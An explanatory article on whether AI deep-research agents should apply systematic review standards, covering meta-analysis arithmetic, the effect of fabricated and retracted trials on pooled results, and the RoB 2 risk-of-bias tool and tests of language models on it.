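# Should AI research agents follow systematic review standards when they weigh evidence?

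## What are systematic review standards, and what is an AI research agent?

In a systematic review, researchers find, appraise and combine all the eligible research on one question, using a method they fixed in advance. Medicine relies on these reviews to decide which treatments work, and specialists in review methods have written detailed rules for carrying them out, including how to decide how far to trust each study.

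An AI research agent is a language model that searches for sources, reads them and writes a conclusion over many steps with little human direction. Its work superficially resembles a systematic review, but it doesn't have to follow the same standards. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer such agents, and doctors and researchers have begun to try them on medical questions. Whether agents should follow review standards matters because the medical literature contains untrustworthy trials.

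### Trials, and how reviewers combine them

A randomised controlled trial (a trial, for short) assigns people to treatments by chance, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment. In an invented example, researchers recruit 200 care home residents, give 100 a vitamin tablet and the other 100 a dummy tablet, and count how many in each group get a chest infection over one winter. Ten people in the vitamin group get one, compared with twenty in the dummy group.

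The risk is 10% with the tablet and 20% without it. The relative risk, also called the risk ratio, is the first figure divided by the second, or 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. The tablet therefore appears to halve the risk. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference in risk between the groups.

But 200 people is a small sample, and another 200 might have produced different counts. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, therefore hold that every estimate needs a measure of its uncertainty. This is usually a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the result. For the tablet trial, it runs from 0.25 to 1.01, so the result is compatible with a tablet that prevents three in four infections and, just barely, with one that has no effect.

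Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies into one estimate, can narrow that range. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) explains that most methods take a weighted average, which multiplies each study's estimate by its weight, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the weights. In the most common version, the weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, a measure of how much the estimate could vary by chance. Larger studies have smaller standard errors, so they get more weight. For ratios, the calculation uses logarithms.

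Suppose a second invented trial has 1,000 people in each group, with 90 infections on the tablet and 100 on the dummy tablet, a relative risk of 0.9. The larger trial receives about 87% of the weight and the smaller one about 13%. The pooled relative risk is 0.83, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.07. The weights depend only on the reported numbers, so the larger trial would receive the same weight even if its data were fabricated.

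### The order of work in a systematic review

Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of study results, comes late in a systematic review, and some reviews leave it out. Deeks and colleagues open their chapter with a section headed "Do not start here!", and Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews in health, describes meta-analysis as optional in its training slides.

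A systematic review starts with a protocol, a written plan that sets out the question, the kinds of study that qualify, the search, and the methods for judging bias, pooling results and rating certainty. Reviewers write it first because they make many judgements during a review, and those judgements should depend as little as possible on what the studies found (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024, *Starting a review*). A reviewer who already knows that the tablet trial came out well could unintentionally write eligibility criteria that let it in.

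Next, reviewers try to find every eligible study, including unpublished ones and ones in languages other than English, because a study's result can influence whether and where it appears. At least two people independently check each candidate against the criteria to limit errors, and Cochrane will not publish a review that one person proposes to do alone. The reviewers then extract the data and judge each trial's weaknesses. If the trials are similar enough, they pool the results. Finally, they rate how certain the whole body of evidence is and draw conclusions. The whole process can take up to two years, according to a University of Auckland library guide.

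Three sets of rules govern systematic reviews. Cochrane's Handbook, which includes the chapters by Lasserson, Higgins, Deeks and their colleagues, covers how to conduct a review. Cochrane marks some of its standards "mandatory", and its editors may refuse a review whose authors skipped one without good reason. The GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) Working Group maintains the standard system for rating the certainty of evidence, and Cochrane has adopted it. PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses) is a checklist of what authors should disclose about their methods and findings, so a poor review can satisfy it if the authors describe the review honestly.

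Systematic review standards keep changing. In 2023, according to the Handbook's change log, Cochrane replaced its own reporting standards with PRISMA. In November 2026, Cochrane announced the Handbook's first chapter on living systematic reviews, which are updated as new studies appear.

### Four questions about one trial

"Can we trust this study?" combines several questions, and much confusion comes from answering one and assuming that settles the others. The tablet trial shows how they differ.

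Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in a study's design, conduct or reporting pushed its result away from the truth. Suppose the nurses who recorded infections knew which residents had the real tablet and expected it to work. They might record a borderline cough as an infection in a resident without the tablet, but ignore the same cough in a resident who had it. Reviewers rate risk of bias in trials with RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool. In its training slides, Cochrane (2022) distinguishes bias from sampling error, which is reflected in the confidence interval. A trial with 20,000 residents would have a narrow interval, but the nurses' habit would distort its result as much as in a smaller trial.

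How sure is the whole body of evidence? GRADE is the system for this, and it applies to all the trials on a question together, one outcome at a time. The rating is high, moderate, low or very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, list five grounds for lowering it:

- risk of bias in the trials;
- inconsistency between their results;
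- indirectness, where the people, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those in the question;
- imprecision;
- publication bias, where studies with unwelcome results stay out of print.

The two invented trials would probably lose a level for imprecision, since their pooled interval includes 1. Ratings can differ within a single review. In the Handbook's worked example, on compression stockings for long flights, the evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots is rated high, while the evidence that they reduce swelling is rated low, partly because the people measuring the swelling knew who had worn them. Risk of bias is thus part of the certainty rating, and Cochrane says in its conduct standards that RoB 2 feeds directly into GRADE. A mistaken answer about one trial's design can therefore affect the rating of the combined evidence.

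A retraction is a publisher's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper's findings. An expression of concern is a milder notice, for a paper that is in doubt but has not been retracted. Cochrane tells its reviewers to search for both kinds of notice, in the Retraction Watch Database among other places, and to exclude retracted studies. Reviewers can do this mostly by looking papers up, without needing an opinion on their subject. But the check only works if someone else has already found the problem and a journal has acted on it.

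The trial may not have happened as described. There may have been no care-home residents, or there may have been 200 and a spreadsheet error swapped the labels on the two groups, so that the tablet really doubled the risk. Cochrane calls a trial that raises serious doubts of either sort a problematic study, whether the cause is fraud or honest error. Trustworthiness screening is the search for such trials. In *INSPECT-SR*, Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) offer a tool of 21 checks for this, and recommend applying them before assessing risk of bias, so that reviewers don't waste effort appraising a trial they will throw out. The checks work on published material and do not require individual participant data, the row-by-row records of each person in a trial. They are not a test for fraud, since an outsider can rarely rule out an honest mistake.

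The answers can differ completely. Somebody who invents the tablet trial can also invent its methods section, with a computer-generated random sequence and nurses who didn't know which tablet was which. A reviewer who takes that description at face value will find little risk of bias. The certainty rating is then based on that favourable judgement, and a search for retractions finds nothing until a journal acts. Only trustworthiness screening is designed to detect the fabrication. An honest trial with biased nurses, by contrast, should pass the screening but still deserves a poor rating for bias.

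A problematic study contaminates any synthesis of evidence that includes it. This happens even to careful people. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a count of 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one retracted trial.

### How an AI research agent gets from question to answer

The products are called "deep research". *Deep Research Agents*, by Wong, Ong and colleagues, describes the pipeline that OpenAI Deep Research, Gemini Deep Research and Perplexity share. They plan, search, retrieve, read, synthesise and cite, typically in 5 to 30 minutes. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) also covers Elicit, which searches and summarises scientific papers, and finds that these systems are converging on the same loop.

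Suppose a user asks an agent whether vitamin tablets prevent chest infections in care homes. The agent may first ask what the user means, then break the question into smaller ones and send queries to a search engine. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) formally describes each search as returning a short list of titles, addresses and text snippets. The agent opens some of the pages, adds their contents to a pool of evidence, and either searches again or stops. Then it writes a report from the question and the pool.

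Some systems split the job among several models. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), an "orchestrator" plans the work and tells "reader" agents what kind of information to look for. An "aggregator" merges their extracts into short reports, which a "writer" turns into the final text.

A trial's weight in a meta-analysis is a number that anyone can recalculate. The agent's report has no such number behind it, yet the agent gives some sources more weight than others at nearly every step:

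- The wording of a query favours some papers. "Benefits of vitamin tablets" and "vitamin tablets trial no effect" will bring up different lists.
- The search engine's ranking, and the cut-off after the first few results, remove most of the literature before the agent has read a word of it.
- The agent chooses pages to open from a title and a snippet, so a confident abstract has an advantage. Paywalls add a tilt of their own: Jaradeh and Auer, in *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, point out that agents over-sample papers that are free to read.
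- Extraction strips things away. A reader agent with instructions to find the size of an effect may bring back "halved the risk" and leave behind how the nurses recorded infections.
- The decision to stop searching fixes the pool. If the 200-person trial is in it and the 2,000-person trial is not, the answer changes.
- In the writing, one trial gets the opening sentence and another gets a clause beginning "although".

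A systematic reviewer faces most of these choices too, but uses a protocol to settle them before the results are known and publishes the methods so that other people can check them. Wong and colleagues list "misweighting of evidence" and opaque ranking of sources among the risks of deep research agents. A user who sees only the finished report is unlikely to spot either.

An agent may well appraise a trial, and a capable model will sometimes note that a study was small or that its staff knew which participants got which treatment, but the standard descriptions of agents do not require this. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) models an agent as choosing among five actions (plan, search, read, analyse and synthesise), and the agent could appraise a trial as part of "analyse" or not at all. The criteria for a good report do not require appraisal either. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis* measures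 whether a report is grounded in the pool of evidence, is consistent across sources and completes the task. A report built on a fabricated trial could do well on all three if it described the trial faithfully.

Accurate citation is therefore separate from sound evidence. Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's agent compile a table of recent findings on cancer biomarkers in less than eight minutes. They checked every entry against the original publications and found no errors, but this check doesn't show whether the publications themselves were right. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) examined about 1,000 agent reports and found that the agents understood their tasks well enough but had trouble integrating and verifying evidence. Those were 2025 systems, and newer ones may do better.

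Jaradeh and Auer propose restricting agents to approved, peer-reviewed journals unless those journals contain nothing that qualifies. This would keep out blogs and press releases, but it would not answer any of the four questions about the tablet trial, because a respectable journal could have published a report of it even if the trial never took place.

### Which procedures, and with what authority?

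The question, then, is which of the four procedures an AI research agent should carry out, and with what authority over its conclusion.

The second half of the question matters because these procedures already affect human reviews in different ways. Reviewers exclude a trial if it has been retracted or if they judge that it raises "serious concerns" under INSPECT-SR. If they find "some concerns", they run the analysis with and without the trial and compare the results. They may use a trial with a high risk of bias only in a secondary analysis. The GRADE rating mostly changes how they word the findings. In another of the Handbook's examples, on giving children probiotics alongside antibiotics, the wording is "probably decreases" diarrhoea for moderate certainty and "may decrease" for low certainty.

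An agent's designer could copy that arrangement, loosen it or tighten it. In the loosest version, the agent would run the checks and mention the results in its report, but the conclusion would be left to the model's own judgement. In the strictest version, a trial that failed a check could not influence the conclusion at all, even if the model had reasons to think the check was mistaken. For the tablet trial, the loosest version could tell the user that the tablet halves the risk, with a note of doubt, while the strictest would never give the user that figure as evidence.

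## How much can untrustworthy trials change a pooled result?

How strict an agent's rules need to be depends partly on how much a bad trial can change a pooled result. A note of doubt may be enough if pooling dilutes a fabricated trial until it hardly matters, but the agent needs something stronger if one trial can reverse a conclusion. The size of the effect can be worked out in part from the arithmetic of meta-analysis, and researchers have learned more by removing retracted trials from published meta-analyses and recalculating the results.

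### One fabricated trial among honest ones

A fixed-effect meta-analysis usually assumes that every trial is estimating the same true effect. Deeks and colleagues give the formula for the common inverse-variance version:

pooled estimate = Σ(Yᵢ × 1/SEᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1/SEᵢ²)

Yᵢ is each trial's result (for a relative risk, its natural logarithm), SEᵢ is that result's standard error, and Σ means the sum across all trials. The standard error of the pooled estimate is 1 ÷ √Σ(1/SEᵢ²), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 of these standard errors on either side of the estimate.

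Suppose a vitamin tablet does not prevent infections, and four genuine trials each find a relative risk of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.20 on the log scale. A trial with 450 people in each group and 45 infections in each would produce those figures. A fifth trial is fabricated and reports a relative risk of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.15. To produce those figures, its author would have to claim about 1,470 people in each group, with 59 infections in the tablet group and 147 in the placebo group.

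The logarithm of 1.0 is 0, so the honest trials add nothing to the top of the fraction. Each of the four has a weight of 1/0.20², or 25, for a total of 100. The logarithm of 0.40 is −0.916, and the fabricated trial has a weight of 1/0.15², or 44.4. The pooled logarithm is (−0.916 × 44.4) ÷ 144.4, or −0.282. This converts back to a relative risk of 0.75, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.89. A useless tablet now appears to prevent a quarter of infections, and the result is statistically significant by the usual convention because the interval excludes 1.

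The fabricated trial is one of five but has 31% of the weight, because its author claimed a large sample, which is easy to do with invented participants. The interval around the pooled relative risk includes 1 again only once there are sixteen honest trials, with 14,400 participants in total. With twenty honest trials, the fabricated trial's weight drops to 8% and the pooled relative risk is 0.93 (0.85 to 1.01).

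Many meta-analyses use a random-effects model instead, which assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial. The model estimates the variance between trials, written τ² (tau-squared), and adds it to each trial's own variance, so the weight becomes 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²). Adding the same number to every variance makes the weights more equal. In the five-trial example, the fabricated result differs so much from the others that DerSimonian and Laird's method, the simplest way to estimate τ², gives 0.19, compared with a variance of 0.04 for each honest trial.

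| Trials pooled | Fixed-effect result | Weight of the fake | Random-effects result | Weight of the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 honest | 1.00 (0.82 to 1.22) | none | 1.00 (0.82 to 1.22) | none |
| 4 honest, 1 fabricated | 0.75 (0.64 to 0.89) | 31% | 0.82 (0.54 to 1.25) | 21% |
| 20 honest | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.09) | none | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.09) | none |
| 20 honest, 1 fabricated | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.01) | 8% | 0.94 (0.85 to 1.05) | 6% |

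The random-effects model does better here because the false result is no longer significant, but this depends on the fabricated trial being the largest. Random-effects models give smaller trials relatively more weight than fixed-effect models do. If the fabricator had claimed a smaller sample, with a standard error of 0.30, switching to random effects would raise the fake's weight from 10% to 14% and move the pooled result from 0.91 to 0.88, further from the truth. If the tablet had really worked, one discordant fake could also have widened the interval enough to hide the benefit.

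A reviewer would probably notice a trial reporting 0.40 when all the others report 1.0, but Deeks and colleagues consider it generally unwise to exclude a trial because of its result, since this can introduce bias. They recommend running the analysis with and without the outlier. A fabricator who has read the earlier trials can also choose a less conspicuous number.

### What happened when researchers removed retracted trials

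The largest test on real meta-analyses is the VITALITY study, reported by Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. The researchers found 1,330 retracted randomised trials in the Retraction Watch Database, then searched the 82,398 citations of those trials for systematic reviews that had pooled them. This produced the count of 847 contaminated reviews, which contained 4,095 meta-analyses with at least one retracted trial. About one in six of these meta-analyses (687) came from Cochrane reviews.

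Xu and colleagues first tried to reproduce each published result from the original data and methods, and succeeded for 3,902 of the meta-analyses. They then removed the retracted trials and ran the same calculation again. This changed:

- the direction of the effect, for example from a relative risk below 1 to one above it, in 8.4% of meta-analyses (95% interval 6.8% to 10.1%);
- statistical significance, gained or lost, in 16.0% (14.2% to 17.9%);
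- both direction and significance in 3.9% (2.5% to 5.2%);
- the size of the effect by more than half in 15.7% (13.5% to 17.9%).

These percentages are a little lower than the raw counts would give, because Xu and colleagues adjusted for the many meta-analyses that shared a trial or came from the same review. Direction, significance or both changed in 20.6% of contaminated meta-analyses, so roughly four out of five had no change in either.

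Only 312 of the 1,330 trials were included in any of these meta-analyses, and those 312 appeared in an average of 13 each. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, a 2026 paper, attributes the contamination to all 1,330, which makes each included trial look less influential than it was.

In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted, as in a comparison of the anti-sickness drug droperidol with placebo for dizziness. Xu and colleagues treated the loss of all the evidence as a special case of a change in direction and significance, so such cases could make up much of the 3.9% (218 meta-analyses). When every trial has been retracted, the right conclusion is that no usable evidence remains, not that the treatment has the opposite effect.

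As in the worked example, the number of trials mattered a great deal. The odds of a change in direction were 2.63 times as high in a meta-analysis of 10 studies as in one of 20 or more (1.29 to 5.38). Most of the contaminated meta-analyses were small, with a median of seven studies for benefits and six for harms. Results on harms changed direction more often than results on benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), partly because harms are rarer and the estimates less certain. An AI research agent that stops after five or six trials is in a similar position to a small meta-analysis, although nobody can recalculate its conclusion with one trial left out.

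Some of these changes would have happened whichever trials the researchers removed. Ben Mol, who investigates problematic trials in women's health, makes this point about the 16% in a letter about the study in The BMJ's *All rapid responses*. Suppose five sound trials each find a relative risk of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.20. Their pooled result is 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99). Removing any one of them changes it to 0.83 (0.68 to 1.01), which is no longer significant.

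VITALITY has no comparison group in which sound trials were removed in the same way, so it cannot separate the effect of bad data from the effect of having less data. One of its subgroup results suggests that having less data has a substantial effect. Significance changed in 15.7% of meta-analyses whose retracted trials had data problems, and in 16.0% of those whose trials were retracted for other reasons. This split is imperfect because retraction notices may omit some of the reasons, as Cochrane points out. Mol is more concerned about changes in direction and size. Some of those changes will also be trivial, because a very small shift can move a pooled relative risk of 0.99 past 1.

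Other changes are hard to dismiss. A 2014 review compared how many dominant follicles (those mature enough to release an egg) women developed on letrozole and clomiphene, two drugs that stimulate ovulation. With four trials, the difference between the drugs was −0.40 follicles (−1.68 to 0.89), which is compatible with no difference. When Xu and colleagues removed the one retracted trial, the difference became 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23), in the opposite direction and clearly significant. A fixed-effect interval can only get narrower as trials are added, so this must have been a random-effects analysis, in which the retracted trial widened the interval because its result differed so much from the other three. A comparison of ACE inhibitors (blood pressure drugs) with placebo for walking distance changed similarly, from 126 (−95 to 346) with four trials to −47 (−71 to −24) with two.

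Two smaller studies look more reassuring. In *What difference might retractions make?*, Fanelli, Wong and Moher (2021) recalculated 50 meta-analyses without their retracted studies and found that the new estimate fell within the original confidence interval in 96% of them. On average, the retracted studies had not inflated the results, though the original effect ranged from about 48% to 270% of the recalculated one. *Impact of Retracted Studies on Meta-Analyses* (2025), a summary from the Paris research centre CRESS, reports the same 96% for 166 meta-analyses from leading general medical journals. Statistical significance changed in 11% of the 166, and the size of the effect changed by half or more in 19%.

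However, staying within the original interval is a lenient test, because the retracted trial helped to set that interval. The letrozole result passes easily, since 0.20 lies well inside −1.68 to 0.89. In CRESS, leaving out the retracted studies would have changed the clinical interpretation of the findings in the abstract for 14% of the reviews, and this figure may be a better guide to practical importance.

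Guidelines can pass these errors on to doctors. Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that had drawn on the 68 reviews containing the 218 most affected meta-analyses. These included 89 clinical practice guidelines and 42 consensus statements. One of the documents, a 2019 Canadian guideline on unexplained infertility, cited the letrozole review. The guideline advised against offering couples aromatase inhibitors (the class of drugs that includes letrozole) on their own, and rated the evidence as level 1A.

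That doesn't prove the advice was wrong. An effect of a fifth of a follicle doesn't establish an effect on pregnancy, and guideline panels consider several outcomes at once, as Na He and colleagues argue in another letter in The BMJ. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, the guideline cited the contaminated review but did not use the affected result. The 157 documents were exposed to bad evidence, but we don't know how many gave bad advice because of it. The count leaves out guidelines in other languages and those that relied directly on a retracted trial.

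*Research integrity within systematic reviews* (2026) describes a Cochrane review on preventing falls whose authors kept a retracted study because, they said, it was not central to their conclusions. They declined to rerun the analysis without it. When Cochrane developed its guidance on retracted studies in published reviews, the people consulted could not agree on how much of a review's data had to come from a retracted study before the review itself should be retracted. Some thought 15% was enough, while others would have required more than 50%.

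The worked example suggests that no fixed share of the weight would be a reliable cutoff. With fifteen genuine trials, the fabricated one has less than 11% of the weight, and the pooled result is still falsely significant. Cochrane settled on judging each case individually, taking into account changes in the estimate, its uncertainty and the GRADE rating. Once the data are in a spreadsheet, rerunning the analysis without the suspect trials takes little effort and shows directly how much they change the result.

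### How common is contamination?

*Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (Tang and Cai, 2025) reports a much smaller number. Tang and Cai matched the references of 200,000 life-science reviews from 2013 to 2024 against 10,409 retracted articles from paper mills, businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell places on the author list. They found matches in 512 reviews. After reading those reviews, they counted 299 (0.15% of the total) as contaminated, meaning that the review used a paper-mill article as evidence, either in a meta-analysis or to support the results of a narrative review, and did not merely mention it. The yearly number rose from one in 2015 to 105 in 2023, then fell to 65 in 2024, perhaps because journals had not yet retracted the newest fakes.

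This is consistent with VITALITY because the two percentages have different denominators. The 0.15% is a share of all reviews, nearly all of which contained no such article, while VITALITY's 16.0% is a share of meta-analyses already known to contain a retracted trial. Tang and Cai did not examine whether the articles had changed any review's conclusions, and Xu and colleagues did not estimate how many reviews worldwide are contaminated.

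The two studies also counted different things. Tang and Cai included paper-mill articles of any design, whereas VITALITY included only randomised trials but accepted any reason for retraction. Only 172 of VITALITY's 1,330 trials (13%) had a paper-mill label, so the 0.15% covers too little to use as the rate for retracted trials in general. As a very rough comparison, if all 847 reviews in VITALITY had been among Tang and Cai's 200,000, they would have made up 0.4% of them.

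An average across all of medicine hides a good deal of clustering by author and subject. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (Lyu, Matbouriahi and colleagues, 2026) found that six people had co-authored 290 of the VITALITY trials, or 22%. All six worked in anaesthesiology or in endocrinology and metabolism. Someone who fabricates trials often produces several on the same subject, and these can end up in the same meta-analysis. In VITALITY, 600 of the 4,095 meta-analyses had two or more retracted trials, and one had 37. In the worked example with four honest trials, adding a second fabricated trial identical to the first moves the fixed-effect result from 0.75 to 0.65 (0.56 to 0.75).

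The risk from a known fake is small on a typical question, but on a few questions fakes may supply most of the evidence. An AI research agent that never checked for fabricated trials could therefore do well when tested on a random sample of medical questions, because few of the questions would involve such trials.

### Trials that no journal has retracted

These figures cover only retracted trials, and many suspect trials have not been retracted. In July 2019, Alison Avenell and colleagues reported serious concerns about 172 trials from one research group to the journals that had published them. More than five years later, according to their letter in The BMJ, journals had retracted 22 of the 157 that the citation database Web of Science covers. Reviews, guidelines and consensus statements had cited the retracted trials 289 times and the other 135 trials 1,989 times. A study like VITALITY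 would count those 135 as sound.

Screening produces similar results. Lyu and colleagues cite an exercise in which reviewers applied INSPECT-SR, the 21-check screening tool, to 95 trials in Cochrane reviews. The reviewers had some concerns about 24 trials and serious concerns about six, but only two of those 30 had a retraction or an expression of concern. Citing recent estimates, Mol says 25% to 40% of trials are too untrustworthy to pool. That range is less reliable than the retraction counts because one of his sources examined manuscripts submitted to a single anaesthesia journal.

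The undercount makes Tang and Cai's 0.15% too low, as they acknowledge. Its effect on VITALITY's findings is harder to predict, because the trials that remained after each recalculation may have included undetected fakes, so the "corrected" result could also be wrong. Retracted trials are also not a representative sample of bad ones, because investigators have closely examined the work of a few notorious authors and hardly looked at most others. An undetected fake might therefore distort a typical meta-analysis either more or less than the retracted trials did.

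## Does risk-of-bias assessment detect fabricated trials, and can AI carry it out?

Reviewers look for flaws in every trial before they pool it, but this may not catch the fakes that journals have missed, because a fabricator can invent a trial's methods as well as its results. The assessment does look well suited to an AI research agent, since RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool, consists of fixed questions and published rules for turning the answers into a rating.

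### From questions to a rating

Reviewers apply RoB 2 to one result at a time. For the tablet trial, they would write down the result (a relative risk of 0.5 for chest infections) and choose which of two effects they are interested in. The effect of assignment compares everyone in the tablet group with everyone in the dummy group, whether or not they swallowed the tablets. The effect of adherence is the effect of taking the tablets as the protocol requires. Most reviewers are likely to want the effect of assignment, according to *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024).

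The reviewers then work through five domains:

- the randomisation process: whether chance decided the groups, and whether staff could foresee the next assignment;
- deviations from the intended treatment: whether residents or staff knew who had the real tablet, whether this changed anyone's care, and whether the analysis kept people in their assigned groups;
- missing outcome data: whether the trial has results for nearly everyone, and whether those without results probably fared differently;
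- measurement of the outcome: whether the method was sound and the same in both groups, and whether the people judging infections knew who had taken what;
- selection of the reported result: whether the researchers picked a favourable number from several measurements or analyses.

All five domains are compulsory, and reviewers may not add others. The domains contain 22 "signalling questions", which ask for fairly factual information. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information", and "probably yes" has the same consequences as "yes". "No information" counts against the trial when the question asks for something the report ought to contain, such as the number of people who dropped out, but when the question asks for signs of a problem, it counts as finding none.

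An algorithm for each domain turns the answers into "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The table gives the full rules for the randomisation domain, which has three questions. It follows the guidance by Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, but combines "probably yes" with "yes" and "probably no" with "no".

| Was the sequence random? | Was it concealed until assignment? | Do differences between the groups at the start suggest a problem? | Default rating |
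|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no information | Yes | No or no information | Low |
| No | Yes | No or no information | Some concerns |
| Any answer | Yes | Yes | Some concerns |
| Any answer | No information | No or no information | Some concerns |
| Any answer | No information | Yes | High |
| Any answer | No | Any answer | High |

Concealment matters most here because a random sequence does little good if staff can see it. A nurse who knows that the next resident will get the dummy tablet can delay enrolling a robust resident until the next tablet is real, and the group given the real tablet will then start out healthier.

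The overall rating is normally the worst of the five domain ratings, so one "high" makes the result high risk overall. If several domains raise some concerns, reviewers may decide that together these amount to high risk. Reviewers can also override any rating the algorithms propose, as long as they give their reasons.

### A trial that never took place

Suppose somebody invents the 200-person tablet trial and writes the report with the RoB 2 guidance to hand.

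| Domain | Invented description | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | A computer generated the sequence. An independent pharmacy kept it and supplied identical numbered bottles. The groups had similar, but not identical, ages and illnesses. | Low |
| Deviations | Neither residents nor nurses knew who had the real tablet. The analysis kept all 200 people in their assigned groups. | Low |
| Missing data | All 200 residents completed the winter. | Low |
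| Measurement | Doctors who did not know the groups diagnosed infections from chest X-rays. | Low |
| Selection | The outcome and analysis match a plan in a public registry, dated before the first resident joined. | Low |

A reviewer who follows the guidance correctly will rate the trial at low risk of bias overall. To get that rating, the fabricator had to write a few sentences and, for the last domain, plan ahead. RoB 2 gives a complete set of results the best possible rating, though an experienced reviewer may wonder how 200 frail people got through a winter without anyone dying or dropping out.

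*RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the tool, defines bias as a systematic departure from the effect that a large, flawless randomised trial would show. This definition assumes that the trial took place. Reviewers usually assess bias from the journal article, the protocol, the registry entry and the authors' replies to questions, all of which come from the people who may have made the trial up. The tool's predecessor, RoB 1, at least had an "other bias" category in which a reviewer could record a suspicion.

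RoB 2 has one question that relates to fabrication. When reviewers compare the groups at the start of a trial, they should look for differences too large to be chance, and also for groups that are too alike. Higgins and colleagues cite the anaesthetist John Carlisle, who examined 5,087 trials and found close similarity more often than chance would produce. Fabrication is one possible explanation. Excessive similarity was also more common among trials that journals later retracted.

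But a suspicious answer has mild consequences. If the report describes good concealment, the default rating is only "some concerns", and reviewers may lower it to "low" or raise it to "high" after investigating. The guidance also tells them to answer the other two questions from the reported methods, so doubts about the numbers do not lead them to question whether the pharmacy existed. A fabricator can avoid a suspicious answer altogether by making the groups differ by a plausible amount.

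An honest trial can easily score worse than this invented one, because omitting a sentence about how it concealed the allocation sequence can be enough to lose it a rating of low risk of bias. In a Cochrane review that Higgins and colleagues cite, only 45% of trials in journals that endorse CONSORT, a reporting standard for trials, reported concealment adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. Many of the remaining trials may have concealed the sequence well.

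If a large trial by an experienced unit leaves out a detail, the guidance lets reviewers answer "probably yes". Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that Cochrane reviewers did this, in one case because an "experienced investigator" had run the trial. This is sensible for honest teams, but it also helps prolific fabricators. Six people co-authored 22% of the retracted trials in VITALITY, so they would have looked very experienced to reviewers.

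The invented trial shows what the rules allow, but not how often reviewers rate real fabricated trials as low risk. To test this directly, researchers could take the retracted trials in the 847 reviews that Xu and colleagues identified and compare their ratings from before retraction with those of other trials in the same reviews. Indirect evidence comes from screening exercises on Cochrane reviews, in which concerns about trustworthiness did not correspond to risk-of-bias ratings.

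Tests of AI risk-of-bias assessment that use reviewers' ratings as the answer key reward a model for agreeing with the reviewers, whether or not the trial is sound. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini-high rate 29 trials twice and scored it against Cochrane reviewers' ratings. After the test, one of the trials, a 2017 study of drugs for retained placenta, was retracted by its journal. The published figures imply that the model matched Cochrane on nine of its ten domain ratings for this trial, well above its average, and leaving the trial out slightly lowered the model's measured accuracy.

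### What the assessment is worth for honest trials

Weak methods distort trial results, and researchers estimate the size of the distortion by comparing stronger and weaker trials within many meta-analyses. In the studies that Higgins and colleagues cite, trials with an inadequate or unclear method of generating the random allocation sequence exaggerate effects by about 7% on average, and those with inadequate or unclear allocation concealment do so by about 10%. In the largest study available in 2019, trials without clear double-blinding exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure similar to the relative risk, by 23% when the outcome was a matter of judgement. There was little sign of exaggeration for deaths and other objective outcomes.

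An exaggeration of 23% would make a useless treatment appear to have an odds ratio of about 0.77. This is modest compared with the fabricated relative risk of 0.40 in the earlier example, but many honest trials can share the same bias, and pooling does not remove it. If four honest trials of a useless tablet all had this bias and each had a standard error of 0.20, their pooled odds ratio would be 0.77 (0.63 to 0.94), which is statistically significant even though the tablet has no effect. Adding trials with the same bias would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer, whereas a single fake would be diluted by more honest, unbiased trials.

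RoB 2 is designed to find this kind of problem. In the tablet trial with the biased nurses, an assessor would rate the measurement domain "high" risk for chest infections. The result for deaths could still be low risk, because the nurses' expectations would hardly affect whether they recorded a death. An agent that reported only a trial's size and journal would miss this distinction.

### How far human reviewers agree

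Most tests of AI on this task measure agreement with people, so the results depend on how well people agree with each other. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, compared GPT-4o's overall ratings of 75 trials with those in Cochrane reviews. The ratings matched for 50.7% of trials, compared with 37.1% expected by chance. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is therefore (0.507 − 0.371) ÷ (1 − 0.371), or about 0.22.

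Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most trials get the same rating. If two reviewers each rate 90 out of 100 trials as low risk, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so 82% agreement gives a kappa of zero.

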